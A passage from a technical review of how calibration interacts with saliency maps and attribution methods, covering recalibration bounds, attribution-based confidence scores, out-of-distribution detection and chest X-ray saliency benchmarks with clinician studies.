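$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert \phi - \phi^*\rVert_2^2 \le 2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$$

where CE<sub>max</sub> is the largest calibration error for any set of visible features. For a guarantee at 95% probability, *δ* is 0.05 and the last term is about 4.9. But a Shapley score of a probability is an average of differences between probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. Two such scores differ by at most 2, and their squared difference is at most 4. As stated, the bound therefore permits any two Shapley maps whatsoever, even if the calibration error is zero.

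Accepting a weaker guarantee does not make the bound useful. The last term drops below 4 only when the guarantee holds with a probability below about 86%, and it drops to 0.1 only when that probability is about 0.1%. The term has the form of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. The inequality is informative for averages of many draws, but here it is applied to one map, which is a single draw of a quantity between 0 and 4.

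For Shapley values, the mean squared distortion over inputs is at most 2 CE<sub>max</sub>, with no second term. This follows because Pinsker's inequality limits the mean squared error of a probability to half the calibration error, and each Shapley score is an average of differences between two such probabilities. If the maximum measured for the vision transformer with zero masking held for every set of features, the bound would be 0.52 before recalibration and 0.016 with ReCalX. The typical error of a score would then be at most 0.72 before and 0.12 after.

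Even this is only an upper limit. It shows that good calibration under masking keeps maps close to the calibrated ideal, but bad calibration may not move them far from it. The ideal may also be uninformative. For example, a network that predicted the class frequencies in the data for every masked image would be perfectly calibrated under masking, but its map would show almost nothing.

### Whether the new map still explains the old network

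ReCalX changes the outputs from which the software builds the map, so the map may no longer describe the original network. Decker and colleagues anticipate this objection. They require a correction to be information-preserving, meaning that the corrected outputs tell an observer as much about the true class as the original ones did:

$$I\bigl(\mathcal{T}(f_S(X), S),\, Y\bigr) = I\bigl(f_S(X),\, Y\bigr)$$

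They prove that a correction $\mathcal{T}$ has this property if, for each set *S*, it applies a strictly monotone function to every class's probability. They add that such corrections keep the order of the classes, so the network's answer to every masked input stays the same.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling does not fit that description exactly, because a class's new probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The conclusion still holds, because anyone who knows the temperature can recover the original probabilities from the scaled ones, so scaling loses no information.

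Preserving information is a weak requirement, however. With two classes, swapping the probabilities of "tumor" and "healthy" is strictly monotone and reversible, so it preserves all the information about the true class, but it would reverse the sign of every score in the map. Temperature scaling cannot do this because it keeps the predicted class, which is a more important protection than preserving information. Even so, the map can change when the predicted class does not. In the three-part example, a single temperature preserved every answer but changed which part ranked first.

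The reply therefore works for someone who wants to know which features carry information about the true class, given what the network has learned. It works less well for someone who wants to know how the deployed network arrived at 0.99, because the network produced the unscaled probability, not the recalibrated one. That person can map the logits, or compare the maps before and after recalibration. If a feature ranks high in only one of those two maps, its rank depends on how the software turns logits into probabilities.

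Sridhar and colleagues also recommend fitting MCal, the correction for missingness bias described earlier, separately for each share of masked features. They found that this reduced the bias more than using one correction for all shares. But MCal is fitted to the network's own predictions on intact inputs, whereas ReCalX is fitted to the true labels. If a network mistakes an octopus for an eel, that example pulls MCal's corrected outputs towards "eel" and ReCalX's towards "octopus".

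## Confidence scores computed from maps

Researchers have tried recalibrating a network's probabilities to get a better map. They have also tried the reverse, using a map to get a better confidence score. Such a score is useful only if it adds information to the probability that the network already provides.

### Attribution-based confidence

Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, start from the idea that a trustworthy answer should survive small changes to the input. An image has too many pixels to try every change, so their method, ABC for short, uses a map to choose them:

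1. Compute the attribution *A<sub>j</sub>* of each feature *x<sub>j</sub>* for the predicted class, using integrated gradients or a similar method with a baseline of zero.
2. Turn the attributions into selection probabilities:

$$P(j) = \frac{|A_j / x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k / x_k|}$$

3. Make many copies of the input, resetting features to the baseline with these probabilities.
4. Run the network on the copies and report the share that keep the original label.

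Suppose an input has three features with selection probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each copy resets one of them. If the label changes only when the first feature is reset, about 60% of the copies change label and the score is about 0.4.

ABC divides each feature's attribution by the feature's value, which turns a contribution back into a sensitivity. With integrated gradients and a zero baseline, the result is the average gradient. But resetting a feature removes its whole value, so the effect on the output is closer to the attribution than to the sensitivity. A faint feature with a value of 0.01 and an attribution of 0.01 has a ratio of 1, while a feature with a value of 1 and an attribution of 0.5 has a ratio of 0.5. ABC therefore resets the faint feature twice as often. Because resetting it hardly changes the logit, the confidence score is higher than it would be without the division.

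Jha and colleagues tested ABC on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 70% of the digits scored above 0.85. Only 19% of the clothing images in FashionMNIST and 26% of the letters in notMNIST scored that high. When the researchers rotated the digits by up to 50 degrees, the scores fell along with the accuracy. Most of the ImageNet photographs they altered to fool a network also scored low. In one, a banana sticker on a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, made the network label the image "banana". The evidence for "banana" was concentrated in the sticker, so removing the pixels with the highest attribution scores often changed the label back to "yawl".

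The MNIST figures show that ABC separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but they are not evidence that its scores are calibrated. Jha and colleagues do not report a calibration error. A network with only digit classes cannot classify a shirt correctly, yet 19% of the clothing images scored above 0.85. The scores for the digits look too low. If 30% of the digits score 0.85 or less, the average score is at most 0.955, so the scores could be calibrated only if the network got at least 4.5% of the digits wrong. Networks trained on MNIST usually get about 1% wrong.

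A correct answer can score low because it rests on one small region, such as the short horizontal bar that may be all that distinguishes a 7 from a 1. The network depends heavily on the bar's pixels, so ABC resets them often, and the label changes. In the earlier zebra example, when one striped patch is reset, a network that needs all three patches scores 0 and a network that needs any one of them scores 1, regardless of which is more accurate. A wrong answer can also score high. A network that recognises huskies by the snow will still label a wolf in a snowfield "husky" after a few patches of snow are reset.

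Another objection is that an attacker can manipulate an image's map, and therefore the score, by making small changes to the image. Jha and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that attacking a network and its confidence measure together is harder than attacking the network alone. That is plausible, but the attacks they tested were designed only to change the label. An attacker who knew that a system used ABC would have reason to target the score as well. This could matter in practice, because Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include ABC among the confidence measures in a report on safety cases for autonomous systems, written for Dstl, a British defence laboratory.

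*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests related scores, which also depend on whether an answer survives changes to the input. In all 16 set-ups using convolutional networks with frozen weights, the paper's consistency score was worse than the largest softmax probability at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Counting how many altered copies kept the label gave an AUROC of 0.742, while the probability for the original image and the average probability over the copies both gave 0.865. A likely reason is that a count of labels ignores how close each copy came to changing label. When the researchers trained the networks fully on the task, averaging the probability over copies beat the single probability, by 0.939 to 0.920, but no other consistency-type score did.

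### Training a second model to spot errors

Researchers can train a second model to learn from examples what a trustworthy map looks like, instead of deciding this in advance. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) started with a RoBERTa language model trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers are phrases from a given passage. They then applied the model to other collections of questions, where it made many more mistakes.

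For each answer, LIME scored every word in the question and the passage. Ye and Durrett added up the scores by word type and position, so one total might cover the proper nouns in the question. They gave these totals to a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and trained it on 500 examples to predict whether RoBERTa's answer was right. They call the random forest a calibrator, but they tested its right-or-wrong decisions, which measure discrimination, and not its probabilities.

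They also built calibrators without attributions. The simplest baseline is a threshold on the largest probability. Another is a forest trained on several of the model's probabilities. For question answering, it also uses the lengths of the passage and answer. A third adds the word types without their LIME scores. The table gives the percentage of answers that each method correctly judged right or wrong. For the last two rows, they took a RoBERTa model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another and used it to decide whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) or whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC).

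| Dataset | Largest probability | Forest with probabilities | With word types | With LIME scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 62.6 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| TriviaQA | 67.0 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| HotpotQA | 63.1 | 64.5 | 64.7 | 65.7 |
| QNLI | 50.5 | 56.7 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| MRPC | 57.0 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 73.6 |

The attributions add 6.7 percentage points on SQuAD-Adv and between 0.8 and 1.8 on the other datasets, as the difference between the last two columns shows. The large gain on QNLI comes almost entirely from the word types. RoBERTa did no better than guessing on QNLI, and because there are only two possible answers, a forest that learned to predict whether RoBERTa was right had in effect learned the task itself.

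SQuAD-Adv is a special case because each passage ends with a misleading sentence that resembles the question. Many errors therefore have the same cause, which the attributions can reveal. When the system answered only the quarter of questions with the highest scores, its average F1 was 92.3 with the LIME scores, 82.9 with word types alone and 72.4 with the largest probability. F1 measures how closely an answer's words match the correct ones, on a scale of 0 to 100.

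A calibrator that has learned to detect this trap is of little use elsewhere. Ye and Durrett measured ranking by the average F1 as the system answers more questions, starting with those where its confidence score is highest. On TriviaQA, the calibrator trained on SQuAD-Adv scored 72.9, below the 76.7 from the model's own probability. Calibrators trained on TriviaQA and HotpotQA transferred better, and each beat the model's probability on the other dataset by a little over one point.

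Computing LIME or SHAP scores also requires running the model many times for every answer. Engineers who can change the model may get better results by fine-tuning it. On SQuAD-Adv, fine-tuning RoBERTa on the same number of examples raised the ranking measure to 92.7 with the model's own probability as the confidence score, compared with 83.9 for the calibrator with LIME scores. Part of that gain comes from the fine-tuned model giving better answers.

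Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATFOOD*, repeated this approach with SHAP and other attribution methods and also reported a calibration measure, MacroCE. It averages how far the confidence falls below 1 on right answers and how far it rises above 0 on wrong ones.

$$\mathrm{MacroCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\operatorname{mean}_{\text{right}}(1 - c) + \operatorname{mean}_{\text{wrong}}(c)\Bigr]$$

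Here *c* is the confidence given to an answer. For the model trained only on SQuAD, the results were:

| Dataset | Accuracy, probability only | Accuracy with SHAP | MacroCE, probability only | MacroCE with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 64.2 | 75.0 | 0.474 | 0.471 |
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 72.0 | 0.539 | 0.545 |
| HotpotQA | 61.1 | 63.3 | 0.502 | 0.504 |
| Natural Questions | 68.6 | 76.9 | 0.531 | 0.520 |
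| BioASQ | 63.3 | 69.9 | 0.499 | 0.504 |

The calibrators with SHAP scores were 2 to 12 percentage points more accurate at judging answers, but MacroCE hardly changed. Some of this gain may come from the word types, since the comparison has no calibrator that uses them without attributions. Accuracy also depended on the attribution method. On SQuAD-Adv, accuracy with integrated gradients was only 65.5%, little more than with the probability alone.

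MacroCE measures discrimination more than calibration. A method that gives every answer the same confidence gets a MacroCE of exactly 0.5, even if its ECE is zero. The values in the table are all near 0.5, so right and wrong answers received almost the same confidence on average.

Sachdeva and colleagues mainly proposed training the question-answering model on extra examples that large language models wrote by varying existing ones. For every dataset in the table except TriviaQA, the lowest MacroCE in their results came from a model trained this way, paired with a calibrator that used only the model's probability. By this measure, the extra examples helped more than attributions did.

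### Using attributions during training

Li, Hu and Chen (2022), in *Calibration Meets Explanation*, use attributions to train the network itself. They reason that a text classifier that has found strong evidence for a class should give some words high attribution scores, and that if no word stands out, its confidence should be low. Their method, CME, compares pairs of training examples, one that the network currently gets wrong (*i*) and one that it gets right (*j*), and adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

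$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{i,\,j} \max(0,\ t_i - t_j)^2, \qquad t_i = c_i\,\lVert a_i \rVert_2$$

Here *c<sub>i</sub>* is the confidence, *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, and *a<sub>i</sub>* lists the attributions of the words. CME computes the attributions by multiplying attention weights by their gradients, and scales them to add up to one. The Euclidean norm of this list, ‖*a<sub>i</sub>*‖₂, measures how concentrated the attributions are. It is 1 if one word has all the attribution and 0.5 if four words share it equally.

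Suppose the wrong answer has a confidence of 0.9 and a concentration of 0.6, so *t* is 0.54. The right answer has a confidence of 0.8 and a concentration of 0.5, so *t* is 0.40. The penalty is 0.14², or about 0.02, before multiplying by *λ*. Training can reduce it by lowering the confidence in the wrong answer, spreading out the wrong answer's attributions, raising the confidence in the right answer, or concentrating the right answer's attributions.

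Li and colleagues tested CME on BERT and RoBERTa using three tasks. For each task, they trained the models on one dataset and tested them on that dataset and a different one. The table gives BERT's ECE in percent, with the three datasets it wasn't trained on last.

| Test dataset | Ordinary training | CME | Ordinary training, temperature scaling | CME, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (implication) | 2.54 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 0.64 |
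| QQP (paraphrase) | 2.71 | 1.66 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| SWAG (common sense) | 2.49 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| MNLI (implication) | 7.09 | 2.65 | 3.61 | 1.59 |
| TPPDB (paraphrase) | 8.51 | 7.77 | 7.15 | 1.59 |
| HellaSWAG (common sense) | 12.62 | 11.64 | 12.83 | 2.11 |

Unlike the calibrator studies, this study measures calibration in the usual sense, and the improvement is clear. Accuracy on the test sets stayed about the same. But on familiar data, temperature scaling alone brought the ECE close to or below what CME achieved without it. Combining the two worked best, especially on unfamiliar data. With RoBERTa on QQP, however, adding CME to temperature scaling raised the ECE from 0.88 to 1.16. Before temperature scaling, a rival training method by Park and Caragea did better than CME on TPPDB and HellaSWAG.

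These results do not show how much of the improvement comes from the attributions. The penalty also includes confidence, so it would lower high confidence in wrong answers even if attributions were equally concentrated in every text. A fair control would apply the same penalty to confidence alone, but the main comparison does not include one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CME depends on how faithful the attributions are.

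### Maps that add up to a probability

The scores in a map can also be probabilities themselves if the network is designed for it. CALM, which Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, introduced, changes the last layers of a convolutional network so that they calculate the map on the way to the answer. One branch gives each location *z* in the final grid a weight, *p*(*z* | *x*), which is the probability that the decisive cue is there. The other gives class probabilities for each location, *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*). Multiplying the two produces the map, and adding up the map produces the prediction:

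$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y, z \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)$$

Suppose an image has two locations with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the probability of "eel" is 0.9 at the first and 0.2 at the second. The map's scores are the products, 0.63 and 0.06, and the network's probability for "eel" is their sum, 0.69. Each score is the joint probability of the class and the location of the cue. Ordinary CAM scores can't be interpreted this way because CAM rescales them after the network has made its prediction.

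As with integrated gradients, the scores add up in this way whether or not the network is calibrated. If only half of the answers given with 0.69 confidence are right, the map divides up an inflated number. Recalibrating the probability to 0.50 and shrinking the two scores to 0.46 and 0.04 would leave the pattern unchanged, and the scores would still add up to the probability.

The location part of the joint probability is harder still to check, because the training data contain class labels but not the locations of the cues. One of the two training procedures uses the network's own estimate of the location instead. In the example, if the label is "eel", this procedure assigns a probability of 0.63/0.69, or 91%, to the cue being at the first location. Another CALM network could give weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and "eel" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Its map would be 0.27 and 0.42, which also adds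 up to 0.69. If the two networks gave the same class probabilities for every image, they would be equally well calibrated, but their maps would place the evidence differently.

Kim and colleagues tested the maps on pairs of bird species that differ in at most three body parts, checking whether the difference between the two species' maps marked those parts. Average precision was 34.3% for CALM trained with its own location estimates, 29.6% for CAM, 27.3% for CALM trained using only class labels, and 15.7% for integrated gradients. When CALM was trained with its own location estimates, classification accuracy fell from 74.5% to 70.4% on ImageNet but rose from 70.6% to 71.8% on the bird collection.

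PiNets, a more recent design described in *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026), computes a logit instead of a probability from its map. It multiplies each pixel by a score that the network computes for it and adds up the results. One version with a very simple final stage classified artificial images of shapes accurately, but its maps located the shapes barely better than chance. A map can therefore add up exactly to the output without being plausible.

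### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The values used to compute a map can also help identify inputs that are unlike the training data. *GAIA* (2023) starts from the observation that gradient-based maps look disordered for such inputs. It uses two statistics computed from the gradients of the network's feature maps.

GAIA-Z counts non-zero gradients. For familiar images, many places in a feature map have no effect on the predicted class's logit, so their gradients are zero. Unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) images have far fewer zero gradients. The method calculates the share of non-zero gradients in each feature map, squares the shares, adds them up and takes the square root. For two feature maps, shares of 0.2 and 0.3 give a score of 0.36, while shares of 0.6 and 0.8 give 1.0, which suggests an unfamiliar image. GAIA-A uses average gradients, similar to the weights in Grad-CAM. These averages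 are noisier and have more extreme values for unfamiliar images.

The table gives the average AUROC for separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones. ASH, one of the strongest competing methods, removes much of the activity in a late layer before computing its score and does not use attributions.

| Familiar data and network | Largest probability | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
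| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 0.895 | 0.993 | 0.975 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 0.743 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.772 |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 0.793 | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.934 |

Both versions beat the largest probability on average, but ASH did better than either on ImageNet. *GAIA* notes that ASH needs careful tuning, while its own method needs none. GAIA performs worse on vision transformers. The maps don't have to be faithful for these results to hold, because the method never checks which parts of the image the gradients point to.

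Later work uses related signals. Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, found that gradients for the predicted class point in similar directions around a familiar input but conflict around an unfamiliar one. Their method suppresses the features that raise confidence in unfamiliar inputs and estimates the new output without running the network again. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how the output changes when the network's weights vary slightly, so its "attribution" is not a saliency map. On a standard benchmark, the version that analyses inputs as they arrive did not beat the best existing methods, but a version that analyses them afterwards did on images very different from the training data.

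Detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting errors, because a network may classify a noisy photograph correctly and an ordinary one incorrectly. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) tested how well several scores find errors in altered ImageNet photographs. On noisy images, the largest probability had an AUROC of 0.857, against 0.760 for ASH and 0.790 for ReAct, another method designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. The largest probability also did better than both on blurred images and on photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. In the *GAIA* tests, which used a different network, ASH was much better than the largest probability at recognising unfamiliar images. GAIA's high scores in those tests are therefore not evidence that it would find a network's mistakes better than the network's own confidence does.

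## Whether better maps go with higher confidence

A doctor who sees a heat map beside a prediction may trust the prediction more if the map marks the right part of the image. This would be reasonable if good maps tended to accompany confident and correct answers. Researchers have tested this mainly on chest X-rays, where radiologists can outline what a map should mark.

### The chest X-ray benchmark

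Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared radiologists with seven attribution methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion. They trained convolutional networks of three designs on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 X-rays. The networks gave a separate probability for each of ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The researchers averaged the predictions and maps of many networks to improve both. The paper describes ensembles of 30 networks, but its methods section describes averaging the best 10 of 120 saved versions for each finding.

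Two radiologists outlined the findings on the test X-rays, and three others outlined them again to provide a human benchmark. Software turned each map into an outline by keeping the region above a brightness threshold. The main score was the overlap between an outline *A* and the first radiologists' outline *B*:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area in both } A \text{ and } B}{\text{area in } A \text{ or } B \text{ or both}}$$

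A map that covers a lesion completely but marks three times the lesion's area scores 0.33. A second score, the hit rate, is the share of maps whose brightest pixel falls inside the radiologists' outline.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 network generally did best. On X-rays where the network had correctly detected the finding, Grad-CAM's overlap was on average 26.6% worse than the human benchmark, and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. Overlap was 76.2% worse for lung lesions but 56.1% better for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Radiologists also disagreed with one another. Their average overlap was highest for an enlarged heart, at 0.720.

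Maps did worst on small, elongated or irregular findings. Saporta and colleagues suspect this is because Grad-CAM computes its scores on a coarse grid and stretches them over the whole X-ray.

### The correlation with confidence

Saporta and colleagues then compared overlap with confidence, meaning the network's probability that the finding is present. For all ten findings, higher probabilities went with greater overlap. The strongest rank correlation was 0.734, for pneumothorax (air around the lung), but it is based on 11 cases. The next strongest was 0.690, for fluid around the lungs. Over all 2,365 cases, the correlation was only 0.285, and the expected overlap was 0.109 higher at the highest confidence than at the lowest.

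Nobody showed that these probabilities were calibrated, and Saporta and colleagues name calibration as a possible confounder for future work. For a single finding, recalibration cannot change the rank correlation as long as it keeps the probabilities in the same order. The pooled correlation is harder to interpret, because the researchers first rescaled each finding's probabilities to run from 0 to 1. If the highest probability in the test set is 0.30 for a lung lesion and 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, both become 1 after rescaling.

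The scoring may also have produced part of the correlation. For analyses of the full test set, Saporta and colleagues blanked any map for which the network's predicted probability fell below a cut-off, which made its overlap zero. If the confidence analysis used these blanked maps, the blanking itself linked low confidence to zero overlap. False positives weaken the correlation, because an X-ray without the finding has no outline to match and the overlap is zero however confident the network is.

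Saporta and colleagues suggest that maps could be safer to use when the network makes a positive prediction with high confidence. The correlation only weakly supports this, because a doctor needs to know whether a confident prediction is right, and overlap with an outline measures only how plausible the map is.

The network detected support devices, such as pacemakers and catheters, with an AUROC of 0.969, among the highest of the ten findings. But the maps' overlap for these devices was 0.163 and their hit rate 0.357, both among the lowest. A coarse grid cannot trace a thin tube, which may explain much of these low scores. The network may also recognise a device from only part of it, in which case a faithful map would leave the rest unmarked.

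A thought experiment in the paper shows why overlap alone cannot settle the matter. It imagines two networks that both classify perfectly. One uses the finding itself, and the other uses a confounder, something else in the image that tends to accompany the finding. Each is paired with a method that reflects what the network uses or with one that does not:

| Network | Method reflects the network | Method does not reflect the network |
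|---|---|---|
| Uses the finding | Good overlap | Poor overlap |
| Uses a confounder | Poor overlap | Poor overlap |

A poor overlap score fits three of the four combinations. In one, the map correctly shows that the network relies on a confounder. In another, the network is sound but the map is bad, and a hospital might reject the network because of it. A good score is not conclusive either. The heart is in roughly the same place on every frontal X-ray, so a method that always marked that place would score well for an enlarged heart, whatever the network used.

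### Whether maps differ for right and wrong answers

A hospital has no radiologist's outline for a new patient, so a warning system would need a property of the map that software can compute without one. Several papers suggest from a few examples that such a property exists. In *TrustNet*, a study of stroke detection on brain scans, maps of missed strokes looked diffuse or misplaced, and maps of false alarms marked unimportant regions. The researchers judged this by eye on six images. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) shows a handwritten 4 that a network took for a 9, and presents the change in its map as direct evidence that errors come from misplaced attribution. But a map for "9" would normally differ from a map for "4" even on the same image, because the two maps explain different outputs.

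However, a plausible map can also accompany a wrong prediction. *Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations* (2025) describes a network that looks for signs of epilepsy in recordings of brain activity. In its false alarms, the maps marked peaks that closely resembled real epileptic spikes. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about heat maps in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*

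Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026). They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then examined 303,768 decisions per network, each about one finding on one X-ray from the NIH, Stanford or one of two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false positives, so there were many errors to detect.

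For each decision, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total score inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

If the chest covers 60% of an image and contains 90% of the map's total score, *E* is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image gets 1. The researchers tested whether *E* ranked correct flags above wrong ones, and whether it improved an error detector based on confidence. The detector used how far the network's output was above the threshold for flagging the finding, and how closely the network's outputs for the X-ray and its mirror image agreed. The researchers fitted the detector on NIH patients and applied it unchanged elsewhere. The table uses Grad-CAM maps.

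| Network and test site | AUROC of *E* alone | Change in AUROC when *E* joins the detector |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.522 | +0.002 |

The distance from the threshold alone had a modest AUROC of 0.607 to 0.685, higher than that of *E* at every site. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding *E*.

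For DenseNet-121, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the NIH once confidence was taken into account, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often correct, and the detector performed worse. With LIME and SHAP maps, the relationship shifted in the same direction between the two sites. Refitting the detector on Hanoi's labels gave *E* a positive weight but still produced no clear improvement for flagged findings.

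Much of the shift probably came from the mix of findings. Suppose flags for an enlarged heart have concentrated maps and are usually correct, while flags for lung lesions have diffuse maps and are usually incorrect. Concentration then predicts correctness overall, even if it can't separate correct heart flags from incorrect ones. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at each combination of finding and site separately, *E* beat chance in 3 of 20 cases for DenseNet-121 and in none of 23 for the transformer. The distance from the threshold beat chance in 14 of the 20 and 18 of the 23.

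Maps carried some information about findings that the networks missed. Missed findings had more concentrated maps than findings that were truly absent, as you would expect if the network had detected some evidence but too little to cross the threshold. The distance from the threshold already captured most of this information. After refitting on local labels, *E* added 0.024 to 0.052 to the AUROC in three of the four tests outside the NIH, so a hospital would need its own labelled cases to benefit.

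The link that Saporta and colleagues found between confidence and location also appeared in this study for DenseNet-121, but it was reversed for the transformer. At Stanford, the brightest pixel of DenseNet-121's map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 54.1% of all outlined findings and for 68.7% of those the network flagged, which have higher probabilities. For the transformer, the figures were 36.8% and 15.1%, so flagged findings had worse maps. However, Grad-CAM was poorly suited to this transformer and agreed little with LIME or SHAP.

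Chapagai and colleagues attribute the lack of signal to the fact that confident false positives come from strong evidence for a finding, which lies in the chest just as it does for a correct flag. They tested only one property of maps and suggest that others, such as disagreement between attribution methods, might behave differently. The NIH labels, which software extracted from written reports, are also unreliable, so some apparent false positives in that dataset may be real findings.

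### Maps and calibration at a new hospital

These studies mostly measure discrimination. Attribution that falls in the right place is also a poor guide to calibration, according to work by Mamun and colleagues that Chapagai and colleagues cite. When Mamun's team tested a chest X-ray classifier on outside data, the share of attribution inside the lungs stayed largely stable while calibration got worse.

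Chiang (2026), in *An Interpretable Chest X-ray Classification Framework Using Prototype Memory and Counterfactual Consistency*, tried to improve saliency maps and calibration together. During training, the method penalised saliency outside the lungs and required the network to lose confidence when software blurred the regions that Grad-CAM had marked. On severely distorted X-rays, the network had the lowest ECE of the five versions tested. But the method also changed how the network separated classes and compared images with learned examples, so the result does not show that better-placed maps improved calibration. The network was also the most accurate under distortion, and fewer errors can lower the ECE of an overconfident network even if its confidence stays the same.

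### What people infer from maps

A person might still notice something in a map that a single number doesn't capture. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, the researchers gave participants heat maps so they could judge whether the AI's answer came from the appropriate part of the image. This assumes people can tell from a map what a network used.

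In a 2017 online experiment, 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether neural networks relied more on a picture or on the caption written into it. The researchers added captions to photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained networks on sets with different shares of wrong captions. They estimated what each network relied on by testing it on photographs without captions. Participants looked at maps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and said how confident they were. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The maps may partly explain the errors, since whenever one of the two methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

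Detecting a network's mistakes is a different task, and most evidence about it comes from medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, most often heat maps. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations reduced uncritical acceptance of wrong answers. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Ten or fewer clinicians took part in 33 of the 51 studies, so even the larger counts are uncertain.

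The review also counts 23 of 34 studies as showing better diagnostic decisions, but some of that benefit comes from the AI's answer and not from the explanation. Jin and colleagues, for example, had 35 neurosurgeons assess 25 brain scans under three conditions:

| What the neurosurgeons saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scan alone | 82.5% |
| Scan and AI prediction | 87.7% |
| Scan, AI prediction and SmoothGrad map | 88.5% |

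The map added 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When surgeons changed a decision after seeing it, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

Other experiments in the review give little reason to expect maps to help clinicians catch errors. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions, including maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians' diagnoses were less accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer. Carlile and colleagues gave Grad-CAM maps to 45 emergency physicians reading chest X-rays for COVID-19 in routine practice, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

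In the largest experiment that Ud Din and colleagues discuss, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps did not make them less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers designed these maps by hand, so the result applies to the heat-map format and not to any attribution method. In an eye-tracking experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, physicians looked at explanations no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe, which suggests one reason for such results. Chapagai and colleagues also cite a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which explanations did not offset the harm that a systematically biased model did to clinicians' decisions.

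The two studies with better results on safety used other kinds of explanation. One presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. Ud Din and colleagues think these formats help because clinicians must compare alternatives instead of looking at a highlighted region. The studies had only 10 and 16 participants.

Many studies measure only whether people like or trust a map. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated gradient maps from three versions of a network on statements including "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." A higher rating is an improvement only if trust rises more for right answers than for wrong ones. If trust rises equally for both, people will accept more mistakes.

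Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* gave saliency maps the lowest average satisfaction score of the techniques they saw. One complained that the map shows where the AI is looking but "not whether it's confident about its predictions". The surgeons felt that saliency maps, compared with maps of the AI's certainty, focused on the most obvious anatomy and neglected the areas next to it, where an error is most dangerous.

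## Maps of uncertainty

Some attribution methods explain a measure of uncertainty, such as entropy, instead of a class score. Others measure how uncertain a map's own scores are. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, point out that these are unrelated tasks, although both produce heat maps of "uncertainty". Suppose five networks, trained from different random starts, all classify a photograph as "eel" with 0.99 confidence, but some rely on the animal and others on the sea floor. Their saliency maps would differ even though every network is confident in its prediction.

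### Tracing uncertainty in Bayesian networks

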